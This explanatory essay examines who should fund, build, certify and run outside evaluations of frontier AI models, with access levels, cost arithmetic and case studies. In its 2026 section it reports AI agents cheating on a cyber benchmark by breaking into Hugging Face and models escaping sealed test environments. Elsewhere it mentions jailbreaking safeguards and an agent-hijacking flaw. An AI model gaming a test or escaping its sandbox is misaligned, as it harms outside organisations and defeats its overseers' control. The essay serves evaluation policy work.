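# Who should supply, certify and run shared AI evaluation capacity

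## Shared evaluation capacity and the five jobs in providing it

Companies that train advanced AI models (developers) test them before and after release, and outside organisations increasingly test them too. Some are public evaluation institutes (government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)). Others are private, including the non-profit METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals nobody gave them. All these evaluators use much the same kinds of resources, namely computing power, model access, secure workplaces, test questions, software and trained people. Shared evaluation capacity is the part of these resources that more than one developer or evaluator uses.

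The field of AI evaluation is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes laws on independent assessment of AI, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Nobody has settled who should expand the field, who should pay for this, or who should vouch for new evaluators.

### Evaluations and audits

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model. The evaluator sets questions or tasks, records what the model does and scores the result. Evaluations often measure a capability, such as the ability to break into a computer network. Evaluators also look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or overstepping instructions, and try to get past the safeguards that stop the public from misusing a model.

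The techniques differ widely in cost and speed. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, begins with the cheapest, in which software puts questions to the model and a second model marks the answers against an expert-written rubric. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Expert red-teaming is slower because specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies are the slowest, and compare how people do on a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

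An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An auditor may run evaluations, but will also want to know who could steal the model, how staff use it internally before release, and who has the authority to stop a launch. These questions matter because a model can do harm without reaching the public, and a test of the released product would miss that. The paper reserves a third term, verification, for confirming a single claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

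Neither testing nor auditing yields certainty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They regard the lowest as the best of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible.

### What the work requires

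Every answer from a model uses computing time, or compute, and an agent working on a long task uses a lot of it. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to consider their budget when setting the number of test items and repeat runs. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less compute counts as good practice. This gap is awkward for outside evaluators, who are often short of money.

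Compute is of no use to evaluators without access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, each specifying how deeply evaluators can interact with the model and how much inside information they receive about it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | Where it might fit |
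|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as the methods behind the developer's own tests | A significant jump in capability |
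| AL3, white-box | Also read and alter the model's full internal state, and set the objective of further training | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A step-change, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

Separately, an evaluator may be given a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the evaluator still only queries the model. The AI Security Institute treats it as essential because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for an inability.

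Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find more, but that access also exposes more of the developer's confidential information. An evaluator who sees word probabilities can work out details of the model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets. Developers can limit the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface, or by bringing evaluators on site. Deeper access therefore requires secure rooms, screened staff and logs of who opened which file. AISI keeps named lists of who may see what, and gives each company and each test exercise its own code name.

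Test sets become less useful over time. If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, a model can score well on material it has already seen, so evaluators keep some questions private. A test also stops distinguishing between strong models once they all score near the top. Evaluation software stays useful for longer. Evaluators can build on free packages such as Inspect, which AISI wrote, and Moonshot, from Singapore, both of which include many public benchmarks.

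Qualified evaluators are harder to find than software packages. An evaluator of cyber or biological risk has to know the subject as well as the models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the expertise has probably had some contact with the companies being tested.

The developer and evaluator also need legal agreements that settle confidentiality, whether the developer may log the evaluator's prompts (the logs would reveal the test), and what the evaluator may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes contract language that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Some agreements are made in advance. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in August 2024 the institute that later became CAISI secured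 access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release.

An audit needs less compute but more documentation. Auditors ask for governance records, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They may also need an on-site room to read documents that cannot leave the building.

### Five jobs, and who might hold them

Discussions of "independent testing" tend to run together five jobs that different bodies can hold.

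- Supplying the capacity: owning or lending the compute, the rooms, the test sets and the tools, or granting access to the model.
- Running the tests: carrying them out and writing up the findings.
- Paying and choosing: funding the work and picking who does it. These make one job because the payer usually has the pick.
- Certifying the evaluator: stating formally that the evaluator is fit to do the work.
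- Acting on the results: holding back a release, ordering a repair, or letting the product through.

Electrical safety shows how the jobs can be divided among different organisations. US workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to have approval from a laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency. A manufacturer with a new power tool chooses one of these laboratories, such as UL Solutions, and pays it. UL owns the test benches and runs the tests. OSHA decides whether to recognise UL, and its inspectors can penalise an employer whose equipment lacks approval. The division can vary even within this scheme. Under some of UL's arrangements, the tests take place in the manufacturer's own laboratory while UL staff watch, so the manufacturer supplies the capacity as well as the money.

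In car crash testing, by contrast, one organization can do several of these jobs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that American insurers fund, supplies its own crash hall, chooses and buys the cars, runs the tests and publishes the ratings. It cannot order a recall, however; the federal road-safety regulator holds that power.

The power tool also illustrates three terms that people often confuse: certification, accreditation and designation. UL's mark on the tool is a certification, a formal statement by a qualified body that a product, person or organisation meets stated requirements. In accreditation, a higher body examines a laboratory's staff, instruments and methods and finds it competent to do this kind of work. Designation is a government's decision that a named body may do a task that the law assigns. OSHA's recognition of UL is effectively a designation,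 though it goes by another name. OSHA checks a laboratory's competence itself before recognising it, so its decision also serves much of the purpose of accreditation. European product law usually separates the two steps, with a national accreditation body judging competence and a public authority then designating the laboratory as a "notified body". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk applications of AI. The most capable general-purpose models come under a different set of duties.

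If a competent laboratory lacks designation, its certificates carry no legal weight. It is worse when a government designates a body whose competence nobody has examined.

In AI, it matters a great deal whether a certificate covers a model or an evaluator. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe. Certifying that an evaluator is competent is a more modest claim, about people and methods, and it could be sound even while tests cannot certify that models are safe.

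The same five jobs are needed in compute verification, which means checking claims about how companies or states use AI chips and data centres. A typical claim is that nobody has done a training run above an agreed size. Checking such claims also requires equipment, access to private sites, trained inspectors and somebody able to respond to a breach, so the parties, who are sometimes rival governments, again have to settle who does which job.

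### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Some AI tests did damage in 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments, reached the open internet and entered outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both episodes and the two companies' later commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access that employees have. In late September, six companies also signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California enacted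 two laws on evaluators at about the same time. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in November, on terms that critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found much narrower than the promise. Within a few months, a few dozen evaluation organisations had far more work than anyone had planned for and hardly any rules governing it.

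### A three-week test

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new model, and its own tests suggest that the model has crossed a severe cyber threshold, meaning it may be able to break into well-defended systems with little human help. The developer wants an outside evaluator to check this result within three weeks.

Three weeks is only 15 working days, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 as appropriate for most model evaluations. Three weeks is still more than evaluators usually get now. NPR found that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, got four, and had to cut the scope of its work.

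AISI's early plan for tiers of testing shows roughly what fits in the time available. Light, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which involve some manual work, take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, with full expert red-teaming, can take several weeks. AISI meant each tier to trigger the next, but running the first two in sequence could use up the time available. For the experts to start on the first day, the developer's own alarming results would have to trigger the red-teaming.

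For that, a good deal must already exist:

- A written threshold, with the results that would count as crossing it, which both sides accept.
- Private cyber tasks hard enough for this model, with scores from human experts and earlier models for comparison. AISI drafts and reviews its experiments, and even the outline of its report, before it receives a model.
- Practice networks for the model to attack, with no route to the outside world. After the summer of 2026 nobody can take that isolation for granted.
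- Reserved compute, and software that already connects the tests to the developer's servers.
- A helpful-only version of the model and a secure way to give deep access to it. On the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, a release decision that depends on the result could justify AL3.
- Evaluators with cyber expertise, security screening, no disqualifying ties to the developer, and three free weeks.
- Signed terms on confidentiality, logging, payment and publication.
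- Some reason for outsiders to believe the evaluator, such as accreditation by a body they trust.
- A person or authority with the power to delay the release if the answer is yes.

Evaluators can do little to make up for missing tests once the three weeks have begun. Charnock and colleagues observe that, with so little time, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, build special tools for the model or repeat a test that failed. Evaluators then rely on public benchmarks and basic prompting, and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

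## Who should supply the compute, tests and tools

Supplying evaluation capacity means financing, building and owning it, and different bodies can do each. The owner decides who may use it and on what terms. A foundation can pay a university to write a test set that the university then owns, and a cloud company can lend an evaluator chips and take them back the next year. People who want governments to "supply" AI testing often mean only that governments should finance it, which is the easiest of the three roles to defend.

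### The public-good argument

The argument for public finance is an old one in economics, better known from lighthouses and street lamps. For a test suite it runs as follows:

- Many evaluators can use the suite at once, and no user leaves less of it for the others.
- Each evaluator gains from what the others spend, because an evaluator who paid nothing can still download a published suite.
- Each evaluator counts only its own gain when it decides how much to spend.
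- Private supply therefore falls short of what the evaluators would jointly want.

Suppose ten evaluators would each gain $100,000 from a suite that costs $400,000 to build. Together they would gain $1 million, so the suite is worth building, but an evaluator that built it alone would lose $300,000. They could split the cost at $40,000 each, but each would gain more if the other nine paid. In general, if n evaluators each value a suite at v, and its cost is between v and n × v, the suite is worth building but no evaluator would build it alone. That range widens as n grows, and a government can pay for such suites with tax money.

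The premise that many evaluators can use a resource at once holds for software, published questions and past test results, but not for much of the rest. An hour on a chip or a week of a cyber specialist's time serves only one evaluator. Compute is scarce, so somebody has to ration it or, for emergencies, keep some in reserve. A developer could open its model to a hundred evaluators at modest cost, but only the developer can grant that access, and public money cannot create it if the developer refuses.

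Private supply can fall short without being zero. OpenAI has published an evaluation framework, and Stanford University gives away the prompts, outputs and scoring scripts of its benchmark HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Releasing such tools brings reputation and users. Maintaining them brings less of both, so the shortfall is probably worst in maintenance. Even where all the argument's premises hold, they support only public payment. A government that accepts the argument can still pay someone else to build and own the suite.

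### Secret test sets

A secret test set is a harder case, because running it can spoil it for later use. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a model on a company's servers has to receive every question in full, so the questions could leak each time the test is run. Unlike a human candidate, who forgets most of an exam, a model trained on the questions may retain them. The paper cites an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none out of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones.

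The risk of a leak grows as more evaluators share the set. If each use carried a 5% risk, the set would have about a 60% chance of remaining unleaked after ten uses and a 21% chance after thirty. Each evaluator's use therefore leaves less for the others, so the first premise is false.

The second premise also fails for secret test sets, because their owner can exclude anyone who has not paid. A private firm can therefore run them as a business. Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, runs the SEAL leaderboards on questions it does not disclose. The public-good case for government money is weaker for secret test sets than for software, but who owns them matters more. Truong and colleagues worry that Scale AI's test questions may resemble the training data it sells, which would inflate the scores of its clients' models.

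One paper proposes keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design is a statement of what the benchmark measures, with evidence that the scores do measure it. The paper compares five existing tests with this ideal.

| Test | Content | Design | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
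| SAT (US college admissions) | Secret | Detailed specifications and validation studies | Candidates see the paper once, while a model's owner could store all of it |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and error analyses | Outsiders see little of the exact tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret | Broad categories only | Nobody outside can reproduce a result |
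| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two unnamed models | New prompts from users, but a public ranking formula | Open | Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of one model and published the best |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost all public | Public | Developers can train on it |

Part of the case for secrecy comes from game theory. The benchmark's owner sets a test, and the developer then decides how to spend its effort. In one model that Truong and colleagues review, the most efficient test must include some randomness, which hidden, changing questions provide. In another, a cautious developer works on every measure because it doesn't know how much each one counts. Both results depend on their assumptions. Openness can work better if a developer responds to a known test by improving its model instead of gaming the score.

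Advocates of full openness reject the compromise because they think any hidden part favours insiders, and they would deal with leaks by continually writing new questions. Advocates of full secrecy reject it because they think reproducibility matters less than a clean measurement. The compromise looks right for tests of dangerous capabilities, except that Truong and colleagues would hide the scoring thresholds along with the questions. If a result could hold back a release, the threshold belongs in the public design, because a developer that doesn't know it in advance will dispute it afterwards.

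The face recognition tests also suggest a way to share a secret test set without disclosing it. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has vendors submit their algorithms and tests them on data that the vendors never see. Developers of advanced AI seldom hand over their models in this way, but a single owner that runs the set for everybody would at least limit the number of leaks. It would also need a steady budget to keep replacing questions.

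### Who should build which test

Public funding does not determine who writes the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford, compares four arrangements.

- A public evaluation institute builds the test itself. It can use classified information and keep the work secure, but this is expensive and does nothing to develop outside evaluators.
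- The institute builds the test with contractors. It gains specialists and keeps oversight, at the price of more coordination.
- A public body, a foundation or an AI company gives grants to third parties, who build on their own. They can experiment and replicate each other's work, but the funder sees less of its quality.
- The developer builds the test. It has the skill and the model, and the work costs less, but it gains from a test that its model passes.

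The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among these but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the expertise is, how secret the information is, how urgently the test is needed, and how far the builder's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

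To choose a supplier, the public body first rules out anyone who lacks the expertise, clearance, access or money. It then compares the remaining candidates on speed and on whether they are independent enough for a risk of this size. If a candidate's interests diverge from the public's, the public body also considers whether it would notice a bad test, and how soon.

The table applies the criteria to a classified weapons test, a cyber range (a closed practice network for the model to attack) and a benchmark for consumer harm, such as a chatbot giving worse financial advice to people who write in dialect. Only the weapons test closely follows an example in the memo.

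| Criterion | Classified weapons test | Cyber range | Consumer-harm benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Rare, some of it only in government | Available in and outside government | Spread among consumer groups, regulators and universities |
| Secrecy of information | Classified | Mostly open | Open |
| Urgency | High | High | Varies |
| Harm that the builder might neglect | Catastrophic | Severe | Small per case, large in total |
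| Model access | Deep | Queries and software tools | Queries |
| Cost | High | High, including isolation | Low |
| Technical skill | High | High | Moderate |
| Ease of verification | Low outside government | Fairly high, since the attack succeeds or fails | High if the design is public |
| Who should build it | The public institute | Contractors, with a public owner | Third parties with grants |

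Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same answer for the weapons test, because the work combines classified material with deep access to the model. They warn against applying that answer to the whole field, because much biological testing needs no clearance, such as a study of whether a model helps novices use published information. For that kind of testing, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify.

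They recommend the same mixture for tests of cyber misuse that only send queries to a model. A cyber range costs more than these tests, and the escapes of 2026 suggest that a fault in its isolation could hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. That is a reason for a public body to own the range and answer for its security, even if private specialists build it.

Developers could easily build the consumer benchmark, but they show little interest in such work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias and privacy, and found developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. The subject doesn't require a government laboratory either, so grants are the natural choice.

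The criteria have no weights, and two officials could sort the same test differently. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework is too rough to work as an algorithm. Some of them also worked for evaluators such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could receive the grants the memo favours. This does not make the recommendation wrong, but nobody has yet checked it against the results of tests built in each of the four ways.

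### Who supplies testing now

Developers do most of the publicly visible testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* takes 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, and traces every evaluation they cite to an evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and the other 166 or so had some outside involvement. The outside evaluators are few, the same ones recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

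The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and developers choose what goes into a system card. It also counts an afternoon's automated benchmark the same as a month of expert red-teaming. Most importantly, "internal" describes who carried out the evaluation. A developer that runs a university's published benchmark on its own model has done an internal evaluation with a test that somebody else supplied. So the 68% doesn't measure the share of tests that developers built, and the outside share of test-building could be higher or lower than a third.

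### What evaluations cost, and what sharing saves

The best public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests AI agents under uniform conditions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, reports that the project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average is under $2 a run, but costs vary widely. One pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model and the software around it. A single pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

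Running an evaluation once also gives a poor measurement. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate was 60% on single attempts but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every evaluation eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000.

Such costs were easier to cut on older, question-and-answer benchmarks such as HELM. Evaluators could reduce HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions largely determined the ranking. For agents, the known shortcuts reduce computing by a factor of only two to three and a half. The article instead proposes sharing the logs, the full records of what the agent did in each run, so that the next team doesn't have to pay for the same runs again.

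The saving is easy to work out. If n evaluators each want a set of runs that costs C, and a share s of it is common to all of them, then sharing saves (n − 1) × s × C. For ten evaluators:

| What each evaluator wants | Separate runs | Shared logs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same runs, once each | $400,000 | $40,000 | $360,000 |
| The same runs, eight times each | $3.2 million | $320,000 | $2.88 million |
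| Half the same runs and half its own, once each | $400,000 | $220,000 | $180,000 |

Ten evaluators who would each have paid for one unreliable set of runs could together buy the eight-run version and have $80,000 left. Converting and storing the logs would cost far less than the runs.

Shared logs have other limits. Sharing logs of a secret test, unlike those of a public benchmark, reveals its questions. Shared logs also cover only models that have already been tested, so they don't help an evaluator who has three weeks to test an unreleased one. And if ten evaluators rely on one set of runs, they all inherit its mistakes. The leaderboard had to withdraw one of its own agent set-ups in December 2025 after log analysis showed that test data had leaked into it. Nobody could have found the leak from the score alone, which is also a reason to share logs. A sensible compromise is to share the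 logs and have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the runs. Repeating 5% of the $40,000 set would cost about $2,000.

The article promotes Every Eval Ever, a common log format that its authors use. Its support for sharing is therefore unsurprising, but the arithmetic is still correct.

### Inspect and the public budgets

Sharing of this kind needs common software, and public supply of it has worked well. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free package, divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that puts them to the model, and a scorer that marks the result. An evaluator can change one part and keep the others. Every Eval Ever can convert logs from Inspect and two other widely used packages. Thurnherr and colleagues cite Inspect as an example of what public institutes should offer to a broader audience.

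Inspect fits the public-good argument almost perfectly, which few other parts of evaluation capacity do. British taxpayers funded it and AISI built it, but because the code is open, neither has much power over its users. One person's use doesn't limit anyone else's, and the software remains useful after developers have read it.

The American institute has less to give away. For fiscal 2026 Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's own budget office, puts CAISI slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million.

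Others want much more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, asks for at least $84 million a year; it had earlier proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute has suggested $50–100 million. A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would establish the centre in law, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it passed committee in June. The Russian daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and that its backers hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Even if it passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

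$11 million would pay for 34 of the eight-run agent comparisons if CAISI spent it on nothing else, so repeating public benchmarks is unlikely to be a public institute's greatest need for new money. Security-cleared staff, secure facilities and private tests are more likely to be.

Even with a larger budget, the institute might not be dependable. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November the news aggregator HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. If that is right, evaluators who relied on its research would have been left without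 new work to use. Thurnherr and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a public institute could become a single point of failure, and recommended a range of suppliers with different funders. Philanthropy is not a safe substitute for public funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

### Does the supplier control the evaluation?

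Many critics of the present arrangements hold that whoever supplies the capacity ends up controlling the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes this criticism of developers, which set the terms for both invited and outside evaluators. The most careful study of the claim, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), covers a different setting, evaluation projects in Africa and joint tests among governments. Its framework is named after its four parts: Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence.

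Power consists of design authority, which is the right to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the compute, data, funding and model access. Access covers the terms of use, such as how long access lasts and whether the evaluator runs the model or only receives outputs. An evaluation is adequate if it is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. An evaluator is independent if it could choose its targets, run the tests, publish and carry on next year without anybody's permission.

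The researchers screened more than 200 sources from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three of the researchers coded every case separately and then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Who held authority | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders held both kinds | Multilingual joint test; a US study of medical models; a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound | None in the joint test; not assessed in the others |
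| Shared design, outside infrastructure | Kenya's part in the joint test of agents | Minimal |
| African design, outside infrastructure | Three language benchmarks (Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench) | Partial |
| African design, partial control of infrastructure | Lelapa AI's language model | Partial |
| African evaluators held both kinds | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, on the sentiment of tweets | High |
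| African design, no models run | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Of the analysis only |

African teams that controlled the design of their evaluations but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Uhura's team, for example, designed its own benchmark but tested OpenAI's models using free credits that OpenAI supplied and could have withdrawn.

However, part of this pattern is true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so an evaluator without infrastructure could hardly score high. The pattern also depends on their coding, which treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but a cloud company's credits as only partly so. Sunbird's high score depends on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. If they had coded that grant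 as partial control, only SAfriSenti would be left in the top group.

SAfriSenti, the most instructive of the twelve cases, used university computers and bought more time from Google and Amazon at commercial prices, with no dedicated funding. The companies gained no say in the work. The ultrasound study did all its computing on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African hospitals had no part in the analysis. So the claim that suppliers control evaluations is too broad. The danger arises when a supplier can withdraw a resource at will and the evaluator cannot buy it elsewhere. This is always true of access to an unreleased model but seldom true of ordinary compute.

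To find out whether the African cases merely reflect poverty, the researchers also coded the three joint tests published by the international network of public institutes now called NAAIMES. The tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom led all three, and the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

Kenya, the network's only African member, took on more work between February and July but gained no more control over the testing. In the February exercise its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, one of only two contributions of new tasks from institutes that were not leading. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, Moonshot, and scored them with its own instruments. There is no record that Kenya ran a model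 in either exercise. Lack of software is unlikely to be the reason, because Moonshot is free software. Nor did Kenya need a developer's permission to run two of the models Singapore tested in February, because their weights were published. Kenya either lacked the compute or was not assigned the work.

Canada had almost the same role as Kenya, translating and analysing Cantonese and Farsi with no recorded model runs. This suggests that national poverty alone does not explain Kenya's role. The main weakness of the evidence is that we cannot tell from published reports whether either country wanted to run models, and they may have agreed to specialise.

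Adan and colleagues see another sign of the imbalance in the July exercise, where automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring. In February, however, the scorer did worst on Japanese, with 18.9% disagreement, even though Japan was one of the leaders. So differences between languages, or in how reviewers mark, may matter more than who is in charge.

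Twelve projects and three exercises can show that evaluators may do substantial work without control over it, including in rich countries, but not how common this is. They provide even less evidence about a firm like METR negotiating with a developer, since none of the twelve projects reported access to a model before release. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African cases, so the datasets are not independent. Some roles may also have existed without being documented.

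There is a good case that access on poor terms is better than none. Without the joint tests, nobody in the network would have learned that two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on safety tests in Kiswahili, or that some answers gave harmful instructions along with a disclaimer. Kenya's fraud tasks added risks that other members had not covered. Adan and colleagues themselves call collaboration necessary and object only when it replaces independent capacity.

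The disagreement is about whether poor access leads to better access. If it does, evaluators should accept it and ask for more. But poor access may remove the pressure for anything better if it lets a developer or a leading institute advertise outside participation while giving up little. *Key Institutional Considerations* takes this second view of evaluation inside companies, and warns that evaluators may come to regard the developers' terms as normal. Kenya's experience supports both sides, since its role in writing tests grew within five months but its role in running them did not.

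Governments running joint tests have little reason to accept poor terms. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, receive compute and model access directly, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. This requires little more than computing time when the models are openly published. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement, and an evaluator who refuses limited access may get none. In that case, it makes sense to accept the access and publish its terms alongside the findings, so readers can tell how much the evaluator could check.

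## Who should run the evaluations

Running an evaluation means choosing the method, operating the test, interpreting the results and publishing them. One organisation can do all of this, or several can share it. Any organisation that does part of the work has some influence over the finding.

Developers that invite outside evaluators often want them to check a particular claim. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. But a developer that chooses the claims can leave out the one it is least sure of. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when problems emerge.

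Running an evaluation takes care as well as skill, and hiring a specialist firm evidently doesn't guarantee a sealed test environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that names a private testing firm, Irregular, as the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Evaluators can reach different results even when nobody disputes the data. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR saw these answers while studying how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. A less careful evaluator could have made the highest guess its main finding. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the whole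 company's. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### The argument for private evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of this work under standards that a government approves. They argue roughly as follows:

- Outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety from published information alone, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to read.
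- A developer that checks its own work has an interest in the answer.
- A government may lack the expertise, staff or speed to do all the checking itself.
- Private auditors can fill the gap if somebody holds them to high standards.

A government that writes the rules, runs the tests and punishes failure could use the tests to reward friendly companies or harass hostile ones. If private evaluators ran the tests, officials would need their cooperation to do this.

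The paper warns only against relying entirely on governments, which leaves room for a public institute that runs some tests. Its contributors include staff of UL Solutions and of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which later became three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. These organisations would gain work from a system of private audits, although the paper states that contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim and did not speak for their employers.

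### What the public institutes have managed

The first doubt about governments is whether they can attract skilled people. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first evaluation the American institute had produced. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also got past the safeguards and got answers the model should have withheld.

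Later work was more demanding. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Governments can hire people with the skills to do this work.

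Maintaining the capacity is harder. CAISI has a small budget and has reportedly lost senior officials. Private evaluators can also lose staff or funding, but a change of administration is unlikely to cause that at all of them at once.

The claim about speed is weaker than it looks. SecureBio is private, but it had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model because OpenAI set the timetable. A government evaluator given the same four days would also have had to cut its work, unless the law entitled it to more time.

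The worry about political power has some support. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. The US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but the choice of target suited a government that wanted to promote American models, and no outside body had to approve that choice.

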